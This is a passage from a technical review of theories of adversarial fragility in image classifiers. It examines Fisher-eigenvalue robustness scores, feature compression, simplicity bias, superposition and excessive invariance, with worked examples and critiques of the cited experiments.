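They also bound the eigenvalue from above. Since F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, its largest eigenvalue is at most ‖J‖² times that of the middle matrix, where ‖J‖ is the most that the Jacobian can stretch a unit vector. In row k of the middle matrix, the diagonal entry is p_k(1 − p_k), and the sizes of the other entries add up to the same number. By a standard theorem (Gershgorin's), no eigenvalue can exceed the largest such pair of sums, so

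λ₁ ≤ 2 max_k p_k(1 − p_k) ‖J‖²

The paper's main text omits a factor of 2 from its upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, while the appendix proves the bound with it. The version without the 2 is false. For example, a network with one input x and logits x and −x gives both classes a probability of one half at x = 0. The eigenvalue there is 1, but ‖J‖² is 2, so max p(1 − p)‖J‖² is only 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues compare designs by bounding ‖J‖ with a product of factors, one for each layer or block. They use the form of these products and the number of layers to predict that DenseNet121 (in which layers receive the outputs of all earlier layers in their block) will be the least robust, followed by VGG16 (a plain stack of layers), ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. This is a weak basis for a ranking, because one network can have a higher upper bound than another but a smaller largest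 eigenvalue. They call the ranking a trend and warn that the weights and the data may change it.

Their first experiment compares an ordinary ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with one adversarially trained on the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a short, effective perturbation. Adversarial training lowered the average largest eigenvalue from 2.38 to 0.82 and the CW attack's success rate from 93.64% to 29.60%, as the view predicts. But PGD, with 20 steps and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, still succeeded on 86.67% of images.

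Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training on one attack and testing on another. A simpler explanation is that ε is squared in ½ε²λ₁, so a fall in λ₁ from 2.38 to 0.82 lengthens the step needed for a given KL divergence by a factor of only √(2.38/0.82), or 1.7. The undefended CIFAR-10 network of Shi-Garrier and colleagues was only 2.49% accurate under attack at 4/255. If a similar network could withstand steps 1.7 times as long, an attacker would need about 7/255 to do the same damage, which is still within the budget.

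The main comparison covers four networks, all adversarially trained with the CW attack and scored on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Average largest eigenvalue | CW success | PGD success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG16 has by far the lowest measured eigenvalue and resists both attacks best, so the eigenvalue correctly identifies the most robust network, although the predicted trend had put VGG16 second from the bottom. The eigenvalue gives the wrong order in the middle of the table. ViT-B/16 has a lower eigenvalue than ResNet18, yet both attacks succeed against it more often, and it is the weakest of the four networks under PGD. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained on a different attack, but a measure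 presented as independent of the attack should not need that exemption.

The alternative score, the average of 1/λ₁, behaves worse. It is 97,685.6 for the adversarially trained VGG16, although the reciprocal of that network's average eigenvalue is only about 11. A few images can determine the score, because a single image with an eigenvalue of one ten-millionth adds 20,000 to an average over 500 images. Very confident predictions produce eigenvalues this small. In a separate comparison, apparently of networks without adversarial training, VGG16 has the lowest score of the four networks on CIFAR-10, 1.04, against 11.44 for ViT-B/16. Yet PGD succeeded on 77% of images for the ordinary VGG16 and on 99–100% for the other three.

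Eigenvalues are also hard to compare across datasets. ResNet18's average eigenvalue was 5.95 on the chest X-rays and 1.11 on ImageNet, but the CW attack succeeded on 37.08% of the X-rays and 95.24% of the ImageNet pictures. Zhang and colleagues accept that the score reflects the data as well as the network.

The strongest reported agreement is with another measure built from derivatives. Across individual images, 1/λ₁ correlates at 0.80 to 0.90 with robustness estimated from a Lipschitz constant, which is approximated by the size of the network's gradient. Since λ₁ contains the gradients squared, this is close to checking the score against part of itself. The score is also slow to compute. On CIFAR-100, scoring a ResNet18 on 500 images took 267 seconds, about three times as long as running either attack.

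### Training on the top eigenvector

Wei and colleagues, who share two authors with that work, use the eigenvector to make training examples. Their complaint about ordinary adversarial training is that it often produces "pseudo-attacks", perturbations that raise the loss without changing the top class. At each training step they compute the gradients for all the classes, decompose the small matrix P, recover the top eigenvector v of F, and change the image to

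x + ε · sign(v)

with ε = 8/255. The network then trains on the clean and the altered images together. They call this SCP, for structured confidence perturbation.

The procedure does not specify how to choose between v and −v, though one may lower the probability of the correct class and the other raise it. The spectral attack of Zhao and colleagues chooses between them by checking the loss. The procedure also takes signs, which changes the direction. When one eigenvalue dominates, sign(v) is the right choice for a maximum-norm budget, because it makes the component along v as large as the budget allows. But it usually adds components in null directions, so the network no longer trains on the eigenvector itself.

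Wei and colleagues also test a companion method, SPP (single point perturbation), which uses no eigenvector. It takes repeated signed gradient steps that raise the sum of the ordinary loss and the KL divergence from the clean prediction. SPP is a useful control because, like SCP, it is designed to disturb the whole distribution.

On CIFAR-10, SCP networks kept 70.47% accuracy under AutoAttack with ResNet-18, 71.50% with ResNet-34 and 72.50% with ResNet-50. Training on PGD attacks gave 62.37%, 64.24% and 62.49% respectively. SCP was also more accurate on clean images with all three architectures, for example 83.24% against 75.38% with ResNet-50. These are good results for a method that takes a single step per image.

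SPP, which uses no eigenvector, came close, at 70.15%, 70.66% and 70.99%. It was ahead under a ten-step CW attack on all three networks (60.33% against 55.25% with ResNet-18). On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it beat SCP under AutoAttack at every depth. Wei and colleagues suggest that so many classes make the estimate of the Fisher matrix noisy. This is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, which sums over all the classes and so needs no estimate. Their other suggestion, that several steps are more reliable than one when the network fits the data poorly, seems more plausible.

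The tests are sound within their limits, since Wei and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the standard Euclidean budget of 0.5, though ten steps is few for the CW attack. The networks were trained on maximum-norm perturbations of 8/255, which on CIFAR-10 are more than three times as long in Euclidean norm. There are no AutoAttack results at that budget, so the figures can't be compared with the 27–64% accuracy that robust CIFAR-10 networks keep at 8/255.

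Their most informative result on this question comes from measuring the eigenvalues after training. All six networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. MIFGSM and PIFGSM are variants of the signed-gradient attack, and TRADES penalises the KL divergence between predictions on clean and attacked inputs.

| Training method | Median largest eigenvalue | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
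| TRADES | 0.3011 | 64.93% |
| MIFGSM | 0.2257 | 64.11% |
| PGD | 0.1438 | 62.37% |
| PIFGSM | 0.1332 | 64.22% |
| SPP | 0.1131 | 70.15% |
| SCP | 0.0287 | 70.47% |

The two most robust networks have the two smallest medians, as the view predicts, but otherwise the relation does not hold. TRADES has twice the eigenvalue of PGD training and is more robust. SPP's median is four times SCP's, so by the formula an attacker should be able to do the same damage to SPP with a step half as long, yet the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only a third of a percentage point.

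## The view that discarding features makes networks fragile

The largest eigenvalue measures how sharply a network responds along its worst direction, but it doesn't explain why the response is so sharp. One proposed explanation is that a trained network bases its decision on a small part of the evidence in an image, so an attacker only needs to change that part. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) introduced this as a "compression" hypothesis, and *Trust but Verify* (2019) developed it. Both call fragility an unavoidable consequence of compression and give the example of an MNIST classifier, which reduces 784 pixel values to ten outputs. But this reduction, like the rank bound, is the same for robust and fragile classifiers.

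In *Towards unlocking the mystery of adversarial fragility of neural networks*, Gao, Mudumbai and colleagues (2024) gave the hypothesis a measurable form. Two later versions by Gao, Lu and colleagues differ in the strength of their claims: the conference paper is titled *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (2026), and a two-page summary is titled *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

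### Compression as an angle

Gao and colleagues compare the network with a minimum-distance classifier, which gives each input the class of the nearest data point. This classifier changes its answer halfway along the straight line from an input to the nearest input of a different class.

Let g be the network's logit for class 2 minus its logit for class 1, and let θ be the angle between the gradient of g and the line. Moving along the whole line changes g by

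D = ∫ ‖∇g‖ cos θ dγ

where γ is the distance travelled. An attacker who follows the gradient instead gets the full slope ‖∇g‖ at every step, without the factor cos θ. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the attacker's path is therefore shorter than the line by a factor of |cos θ|. Gao and colleagues use |cos θ| as their measure of compression. At 1, the network responds to exactly the direction that separates the two inputs. At 0.2, an attacker needs only a fifth of the distance.

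### Two classifiers with the same rank

Suppose two classes in d dimensions have their centres at a(1, …, 1) and −a(1, …, 1). A linear classifier that sums all the coordinates has its boundary at a distance of a√d from each centre, while one that uses only the first coordinate has its boundary at a distance of a. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the first distance is about 55 times the second. The angle between the one-coordinate classifier's gradient and the line between the centres has a cosine of 1/√d, or about 0.018, which accounts for the whole difference.

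Each classifier's logit difference has the form w·x, so its Fisher matrix has rank one, and the only non-zero eigenvalue is p₁p₂‖w‖², where p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities. If both logit differences equal s at the first centre, the class probabilities there are the same, and the eigenvalues differ only through ‖w‖². The all-coordinates classifier has d weights of s/(ad), so ‖w‖² = s²/(a²d). The one-coordinate classifier has a single non-zero weight, s/a, so ‖w‖² = s²/a² and its eigenvalue is d times as large.

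The output Fisher matrix has the same rank for these classifiers, although one is 55 times as easy to fool. If compression explains fragility, the explanation must therefore depend on which features contribute to the sensitive direction rather than on the number of sensitive directions.

The eigenvalue differs between the two classifiers only because the example fixes the logits at the centres. Multiplying all the weights of the all-coordinates classifier by √d does not move its boundary. On the boundary, where both classes have probability one half, its eigenvalue then equals that of the one-coordinate classifier.

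The gap also depends on measuring perturbations by Euclidean length. Under a maximum-norm limit of *a*, an attacker can change every coordinate by *a* at once, which is enough to reach either boundary, so using more coordinates gives no protection in this example.

### How the theorem produces a gap of √d

The main theorem concerns artificial inputs x = Az, where A is a d × d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers and z is a vector of d entries, each +1 or −1. Each input is therefore a sum of the columns of A, some with their signs reversed, and its class is the sign given to the last column. Each column is about √d long. Gao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any two inputs from opposite classes are at least α√d apart, for some constant α.

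They then consider a linear network of any depth with one output per class. For each of the 2^d inputs, the output for the correct class is exactly +1 and the other output is exactly −1. They prove that a perturbation whose size does not grow with d can reverse the network's answer.

The outputs must not depend on the first d − 1 signs, so the network's weights must be at right angles to the first d − 1 columns, which leaves only one direction for them. The last column is about √d long but points in a random direction, so its component along the remaining direction is a standard Gaussian number, typically a little under 1 in size. The network responds only to this component, so moving the input along that direction by twice the component's size swaps the two outputs.

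Only one linear function gives exact outputs on these data, so every linear network that satisfies the condition ignores the rest of the last column, and the theorem doesn't show that training causes networks to discard it. The minimum-distance classifier can use that part because it compares an input with all 2^d data points, which no linear function can do. The gap of √d is therefore between a linear classifier and a far more flexible one.

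For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues prove that an attacker can change two logits as much as they change between two nearby inputs by using only the part of the difference between the inputs that lies in the span of the two logit gradients. To get a gap of √d, they model the gradients and the difference as independent Gaussian vectors. The squared length of the part the attacker needs is then 2 on average, compared with d for the whole difference. This assumes that a network's gradients align with the difference between classes no better than chance, which is most of what the theory is meant to explain.

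### Measurements on trained networks

Gao and colleagues tested the linear theorem with d = 12, after multiplying every column of A except the last by 5. Of 50 trained networks, 20 classified all the training data correctly, and 18 of those had weights close to the predicted direction. In these 18, |cos θ| averaged 0.36, against a predicted 0.33, so an attacker could change a network's answer with a perturbation about 36% as large as the minimum-distance classifier would require.

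One network in a separate set of ten also classified the training data perfectly, but its weights were almost at right angles to the predicted direction. Its |cos θ| was 0.78, compared with the predicted value of 0.07. Perfect accuracy requires outputs with the right sign, but they need not be exactly ±1. This network had kept most of the feature that it should have lost according to the theorem.

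In ReLU networks with d = 17, the cosine was about 0.15, and the perturbation needed was also about 0.15 of the last column's length. The agreement is less close for real images. For MNIST, Gao and colleagues took five pictures of a 7 and erased part of the upper stroke until a convolutional network classified each one as a 1. They treated half the distance between the original and the altered picture as the smallest change that would alter a person's answer. The table gives the perturbations as shares of that half-distance.

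| Picture | \|cos θ\| at the picture | Perturbation predicted from the whole line | Perturbation the attack needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The angle at the picture predicts the result well only for the first of the five. The prediction from the whole line is close for four of them, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the attack on the fourth missed a shorter perturbation. But this prediction is the change in g along the line divided by the gradient's length at the 7, so its success mostly shows that g is close to linear over the length of the attack. That could equally be true of a network that had discarded nothing. The results also don't show a gap of order √d, since 1/√d is 0.036 for 784 pixels and the smallest share in the last column is seven times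 that.

The ImageNet results fit the theory better. Gao and colleagues matched four photographs of English springers with the nearest photographs of Afghan hounds. Perturbations about 5.8 long, or 6–7% of half the distance between the photographs, made Inception-ResNet-v2 classify the springers as Afghan hounds. (The paper prints 7.2% and 8.3% for the first two, but the lengths it reports give 5.9% and 7.2%.) The cosines they list along the lines are at most 0.02 in absolute value, and most are below 0.01.

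These cosines are hard to interpret because most of the difference between two photographs of dogs is in the background, pose and lighting. A good breed classifier should ignore these, so its gradient would also be poorly aligned with the difference. For the same reason, half the distance between the photographs is probably much more than the smallest change that would turn one breed into the other.

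### Networks that ignore features they could have used

Better evidence comes from data in which the useful features are known in advance. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a two-class dataset with 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the class perfectly on its own. For one coordinate, a single threshold separates the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

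A classifier that averages the evidence from all d coordinates has a boundary at a distance of order √d from the data. The trained networks relied only on the simple coordinate, which leaves the boundary at a distance of order 1. Shah and colleagues showed this reliance by shuffling coordinates between examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the 49 complex ones didn't affect their predictions. Networks reached 100% accuracy when the simple coordinate was absent, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

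The same thing happened with images. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, each image had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, relied entirely on the digit, though GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues then computed universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many inputs. Across three datasets, 99.3–99.9% of the perturbation fell on the one feature that the networks used.

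This is the one-coordinate classifier of the earlier example, reached by ordinary training, and the rank would again not reveal it.

Shah and colleagues prove that, on a simplified dataset, gradient descent gives the simple coordinate a weight about √d times the complex one's. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined this bias more generally and established it for networks with one hidden layer. The preference can reduce accuracy. When the simple coordinate predicted the class only 95% of the time, small networks still relied on it and made about 5% errors, although the same data contained perfect predictors. Adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary somewhat by combining several simple features, but the networks still ignored the complex ones.

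Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same holds for natural images. The features they study are separate, equally reliable and easy to count, unlike those of a photograph.

### Low cosines without discarded features

A gradient can also be poorly aligned because a network responds to something useless. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens in a linear classifier when the data vary in only a few directions.

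Suppose one class is at the point (11, 1) and the other is at (9, 1). Only the first coordinate differs, so the best boundary is where it equals 10, at a distance of 1 from each point. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss instead finds the boundary with the smallest weights and bias that separate the classes, where the bias (the constant added to the score) counts as one more weight. Since the second coordinate is always 1, its weight also adds a constant to the score and can replace part of the bias. The resulting weights are 1 and −5, with a bias of −5, which puts the boundary only 0.20 from each point.

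The cosine between these weights and the line joining the points is also 0.20, which Gao and colleagues would count as strong compression. But the classifier hasn't discarded any evidence. It is fragile because it responds to a direction in which the data never vary, like the networks that Melamed and colleagues studied. A low cosine alone therefore doesn't show that a network has discarded useful features. The distinction matters for defence because a network that discards useful features needs to use more features, whereas one that responds to directions in which the data never vary needs to use fewer.

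Nar and colleagues also found that a convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes can have a very low-rank representation. The activities in its second-to-last layer varied in only two of 84 dimensions across the training images. They then trained a network to tell planes from horses with a loss that compares pairs of images from opposite classes. Its test accuracy was 94.65%, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy, and PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks needed much larger perturbations to succeed. They blame the combination of low-rank features and cross-entropy for the vulnerability, not low rank alone.

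### Features worth discarding

The main reply to the compression view is that some features are too unreliable to keep. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) takes the opposite view from Gao and colleagues. In its framework, a classifier that uses any unnecessary feature is not robust, while one that misses necessary features loses accuracy but can still be robust.

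*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) describes a simple model in which a classifier that discards nearly all the features is more robust than one that uses many. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class with probability p. Many weak features each lean towards the correct class by a small amount η. A classifier that adds up enough weak features can be almost perfectly accurate. But an attacker with a maximum-norm budget of 2η can make all of them lean the other way, reducing the classifier's accuracy to at most 1%, according to *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020). A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps accuracy p under any budget below 1.

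The apparent contradiction between this and the example with the two centres comes largely from measuring changes to the input in different norms. Suppose there are 3,072 weak features, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and η is 10/√3072, or 0.18. (This gives a budget 2η of 20/√d, the figure in the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023).) In the maximum norm, a typical input is 0.18 from the weak-feature classifier's boundary and 1 from the strong-feature classifier's. In Euclidean length, the distances are 10 and 1, because changing all 3,072 weak features by 0.18 each gives a total length of 10. The weak-feature classifier is therefore less robust in the maximum norm but more robust in Euclidean length. The theorems of Gao and colleagues use Euclidean length, so they don't conflict with a result about maximum-norm attacks.

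Experiments on real images give some support to the reply. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* ranked MNIST pixels by how strongly they correlate with the class and trained models on more and more of them. Beyond a certain point, adding weakly correlated pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness. Adversarially trained models gave weight to only a few strongly correlated pixels. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of PCA in which each component depends on only a few pixels. Classifiers built on these components lost accuracy more gradually under attack than those built on ordinary PCA.

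The best-known form of the reply comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature non-robust if it predicts the class well but an attacker can easily reverse it. To show that such features exist, they perturbed images towards a different class, relabelled them with that class and trained new networks on them. These networks classified ordinary images well. The faint patterns that attackers add must therefore carry real information about the class, and ordinary training keeps them because they improve accuracy.

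Ziqing Lu, a co-first author of the 2026 papers, told the University of Iowa (2026) that fragility is a mathematical consequence of compression, not just a result of non-robust features in the data. Gao and colleagues cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are. The compression and non-robust-feature accounts may partly overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with meaningful ones, and others to dataset artefacts. A network that relies on a small fragment of a meaningful pattern fits both accounts.

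The claim that discarding features is the root cause of fragility is harder to defend. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are irregular blind spots specific to one trained network and use no feature of the data. A network's selection of features would not easily explain these bugs.

### Compression by packing features together

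Recent work has also studied compression that discards no features. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features share directions and interfere with one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) trained 30 small models on artificial features and varied how often each feature appeared. When features were rarer, the models packed more of them into each dimension and became easier to attack, because an attacker can make small changes to many interfering features, and the effects add up in one target. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also concludes that vulnerability can be a by-product of this kind of compression.

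*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) supports the compression view more directly. It finds that networks whose weights have a compressible structure can have a few highly sensitive directions in their representations, which attackers exploit, and that this weakness persists under adversarial training.

In models with superposition, however, discarding features can make a network robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gave small models a mixture of robust and non-robust features. At two of the sparsity levels tested, ordinary training kept every feature. Adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust ones at every level, even when the model had room for all the features.

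## The view that insensitivity is itself a weakness

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when it should change it. Suppose someone edits a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8, and the network still answers 3. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses the term *invariance-based adversarial example* for an altered input that a person would put in a different class but that leaves the network's output, or the activations of one of its layers, unchanged. The paper argues that such insensitivity is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability.

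The three-input classifier from earlier has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂, so changing only x₃ moves the input along a null direction. Suppose people decide the class by the sign of x₃, and the score happens to have the same sign as x₃ throughout the training data. The classifier then labels all of those data correctly. But changing x₃ from 1 to −1 reverses the right answer and leaves the output unchanged, so the classifier is now wrong.

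Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal infer that a perturbation acts only through its components outside the null directions. This is therefore true of changes in the output but not of errors, because an error is a mismatch between the output and the right answer, and an attacker can cause one by changing either.

A larger null space allows more such errors, though most null directions are harmless. Even a CIFAR-10 network that had learned the true class probabilities perfectly would have at least 3,063 null directions at every image. A null direction is harmful when moving the image along it would change a person's answer.

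### Different inputs with identical features

*Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2022) explains how to find some null directions directly from a network's weights. For example, suppose a first layer has three inputs and two units, and its weight matrix has rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃, and both sums are zero for the vector (1, −1, 1).

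The input (0, 1, 0), a bright pixel between two dark ones, gives both units the value 1. Adding the null vector turns it into (1, 0, 1), a dark pixel between two bright ones, which also gives both units the value 1. Every later layer receives the same numbers, so the output is identical whatever those layers compute.

Ozbulak and his co-authors counted the independent null vectors of the first weight matrix in ten image classifiers. AlexNet had 299, ResNet-50 had 84 and the small transformer DeiT-Tiny had 576, but four, including VGG-16, had none. Repeating one of ResNet-50's null vectors across a photograph visibly distorted the photograph but did not change the prediction. The network's output still changes slightly in practice, because rounding leaves a product of up to about 10⁻⁷ where it should be zero in theory, and later layers can amplify this error.

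They also claim that collisions are inevitable in any network with a layer that has fewer outputs than inputs. This is too strong, because a network that turns x into (x, x) and then adds the two numbers outputs 2x, which is different for every x. Its second layer has the null vector (1, −1), but the first layer never produces two sets of activities that differ by a multiple of it. The conclusion still holds for image classifiers, because every continuous function from 3,072 numbers to ten gives some different inputs the same output.

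This view does not carry over to text, which consists of discrete tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models give different texts different internal representations. It also reports that billions of tests on six models found no two texts with the same representation.

Collisions from the first layer are fairly weak evidence that insensitivity is dangerous. The added pattern looks like noise. Enough of it makes the picture unrecognisable, but it doesn't turn one object into another. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) even proposes using the null space as a safeguard, to identify inputs unlike the training data.

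### Exchanging what the classifier ignores

Jacobsen and his co-authors found a way to change the object itself. They built the fully invertible RevNet, a network that discards nothing until its last step. It turns an image of d numbers into d other numbers, and every step can be reversed. The first C of the final numbers, z_s, are the logits, and the remaining d − C, z_n, are not used for classification. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet test images, about as many as the ordinary VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%).

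The attack needs no search. Run two images through the network, combine the logits of the first with the ignored numbers of the second, and run the network backwards:

x_new = F⁻¹(z_s from image 1, z_n from image 2)

The new image looks like the second one, but the network gives it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attack worked for almost any pair of images on both MNIST and ImageNet. Jacobsen and colleagues got similar results from an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting an image over 3,000 gradient steps so that its logits approximately matched those of another.

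Any ImageNet classifier of this design must ignore all but 1,000 of its final numbers. Yet in the MNIST network, a second classifier trained only on the ignored numbers, z_n, had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the logits.

Cross-entropy training allows this for a reason that the chain rule for mutual information makes clear. With Y for the class and X for the image,

I(Y;X) = I(Y;z_s) + I(Y;z_n | z_s)

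Training raises the first term, the information about the class in the logits. Once the logits predict the class well, the second term is close to zero because z_n adds almost nothing to what the logits already provide. But z_n can still hold a complete second copy of the class information. The loss does not penalize logits that ignore this copy, so an attacker can change it without changing the output.

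Ignoring a single direction can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Jacobsen and colleagues tested a rule for telling points on a small sphere from points on a larger one with the same centre, in a space of many dimensions. The rule measures a point's distance from the centre but leaves out the last coordinate. It classified the data perfectly, since one coordinate among many contributes little to the distance. But changing only that coordinate can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output, and the rule does no better than chance on points altered this way.

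Their proposed remedy, *independence cross-entropy*, adds a second classifier trained to predict the class from z_n. The network learns to classify from its logits while making the second classifier fail. A further loss term encourages z_s and z_n to be independent. On MNIST this did not reduce accuracy, and exchanging z_n between two digits now changed the handwriting style but not the digit.

The remedy is incomplete even there. The theorem assumes that z_n ends up with no information about the class, but a classifier trained on z_n afterwards had an error rate of only 27.7%, compared with about 90% for guessing.

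They also added one pixel to each training digit, in a position that revealed the class, and removed it for testing. The invertible network's error rate was 57.1% when trained with ordinary cross-entropy and 34.7% with the new loss. The paper also reports a larger improvement, of up to 38 points, which seems to be relative to a ResNet with a 73.8% error rate. They tested the loss only on MNIST and its variants.

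### Images that only a network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested how far what networks ignore differs from what people ignore. To make a *model metamer*, they started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the activities in a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural image. The later layers match too, and the network gives the metamer the same class as the original. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise the same object in the metamer.

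Participants chose among 16 categories. They often recognised metamers from early layers, but their choices were close to chance for metamers from the last layers of ten standard vision networks. The same happened with two speech networks. It also happened with networks trained without class labels, so the cross-entropy loss that Jacobsen and colleagues blame can't be the whole explanation.

Much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers matched to several networks at once are easier for people to recognise. This makes sense in terms of null spaces, because a small change has to be null for every network in the group. Fewer directions meet that condition, and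 those that do are more likely to be irrelevant to the task.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, while training on random noise did not. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, however, the correlation between a network's robustness and how recognisable its metamers were was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Robust training also does not remove either kind of error. For 12 output units of a robust ResNet50, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) produced images close to a natural photograph that silenced the unit, and images far from the photograph that left the unit's activity unchanged.

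### Robust networks that miss visible changes

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue that defences against small perturbations can make networks too insensitive. Their definition of adversarial examples that exploit this insensitivity is narrower than that of Jacobsen and colleagues, because the change must stay within a size limit and people must see another valid class, not just noise. But only the network's final answer has to stay the same.

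The argument starts with how people measure distance between images. A distance is *aligned* with human judgement if, for any image x, every image in the same class is closer to x than any image of another class. Ordinary norms fail this test badly. Replacing the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, but adding random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easily recognisable.

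Let ε* be the length of the smallest change that gives x a different right answer. A network trained to keep its answer up to a budget below ε* may still change it under longer perturbations that don't affect the right answer. If the budget is above ε*, training requires the network to keep its old answer for an image that now belongs to another class. So under a misaligned distance, no choice of budget rules out both errors.

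Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is no easier than solving the classification problem. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance that is 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

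They tested the argument on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and altered the test digit to look more like it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand for the maximum-norm budgets. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

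With a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, the algorithm succeeded on 21% of digits and hand editing on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. A version of the algorithm that could change a few pixels by any amount succeeded on 55%, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The table shows how often networks agreed with the new label when people's label had changed.

| Network | A few pixels changed | Maximum norm 0.3 | Maximum norm 0.4 |
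| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training, maximum norm 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, Euclidean 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS (another defence) | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one. Some entries test a defence beyond its intended budget, but the 0% for PGD training at 0.3 is within budget. The samples are small, with only 21 of the algorithm's 100 digits at 0.3 meeting the 70% threshold. The undefended network also misclassified two thirds of the digits at that budget, so the defences worsened an existing failure.

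When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even training with a budget below 0.1 reduced agreement. Jacobsen (2019) had reported the same effect of robust training in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

The most telling case is a defence mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any perturbation within a maximum norm of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network kept the original label for 96% but matched the human label for only 63%. On the 50 hand-edited digits, it matched the human label for 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer will stay the same even when the perturbation changes the right answer.

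Tramèr and colleagues use *overly robust* features to explain why so much insensitivity doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. Suppose x₁ is always +½ or −½ and its sign decides the right answer, while x₂ is +1 or −1 and its sign nearly always matches that of x₁ in the dataset. A classifier that uses only x₂ is accurate and withstands any maximum-norm perturbation up to 0.99. But a change of slightly more than ½ to x₁ reverses the right answer without affecting the classifier. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is probably such a feature, since it helps to predict an 8 in this dataset but would be of little use for recognizing digits in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made such shortcuts less useful and improved agreement with people, though networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less than an undefended one did.

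These results are compatible with the metamer experiments, in which adversarial training helped, because the two measure different things. A metamer has to match the original image's activations across a whole layer and can be any distance from that image, whereas Tramèr and colleagues consider only the final answer and only nearby images. Adversarial training can make the final answer too stable near each training image and still bring the hidden layers' features closer to those that people use.

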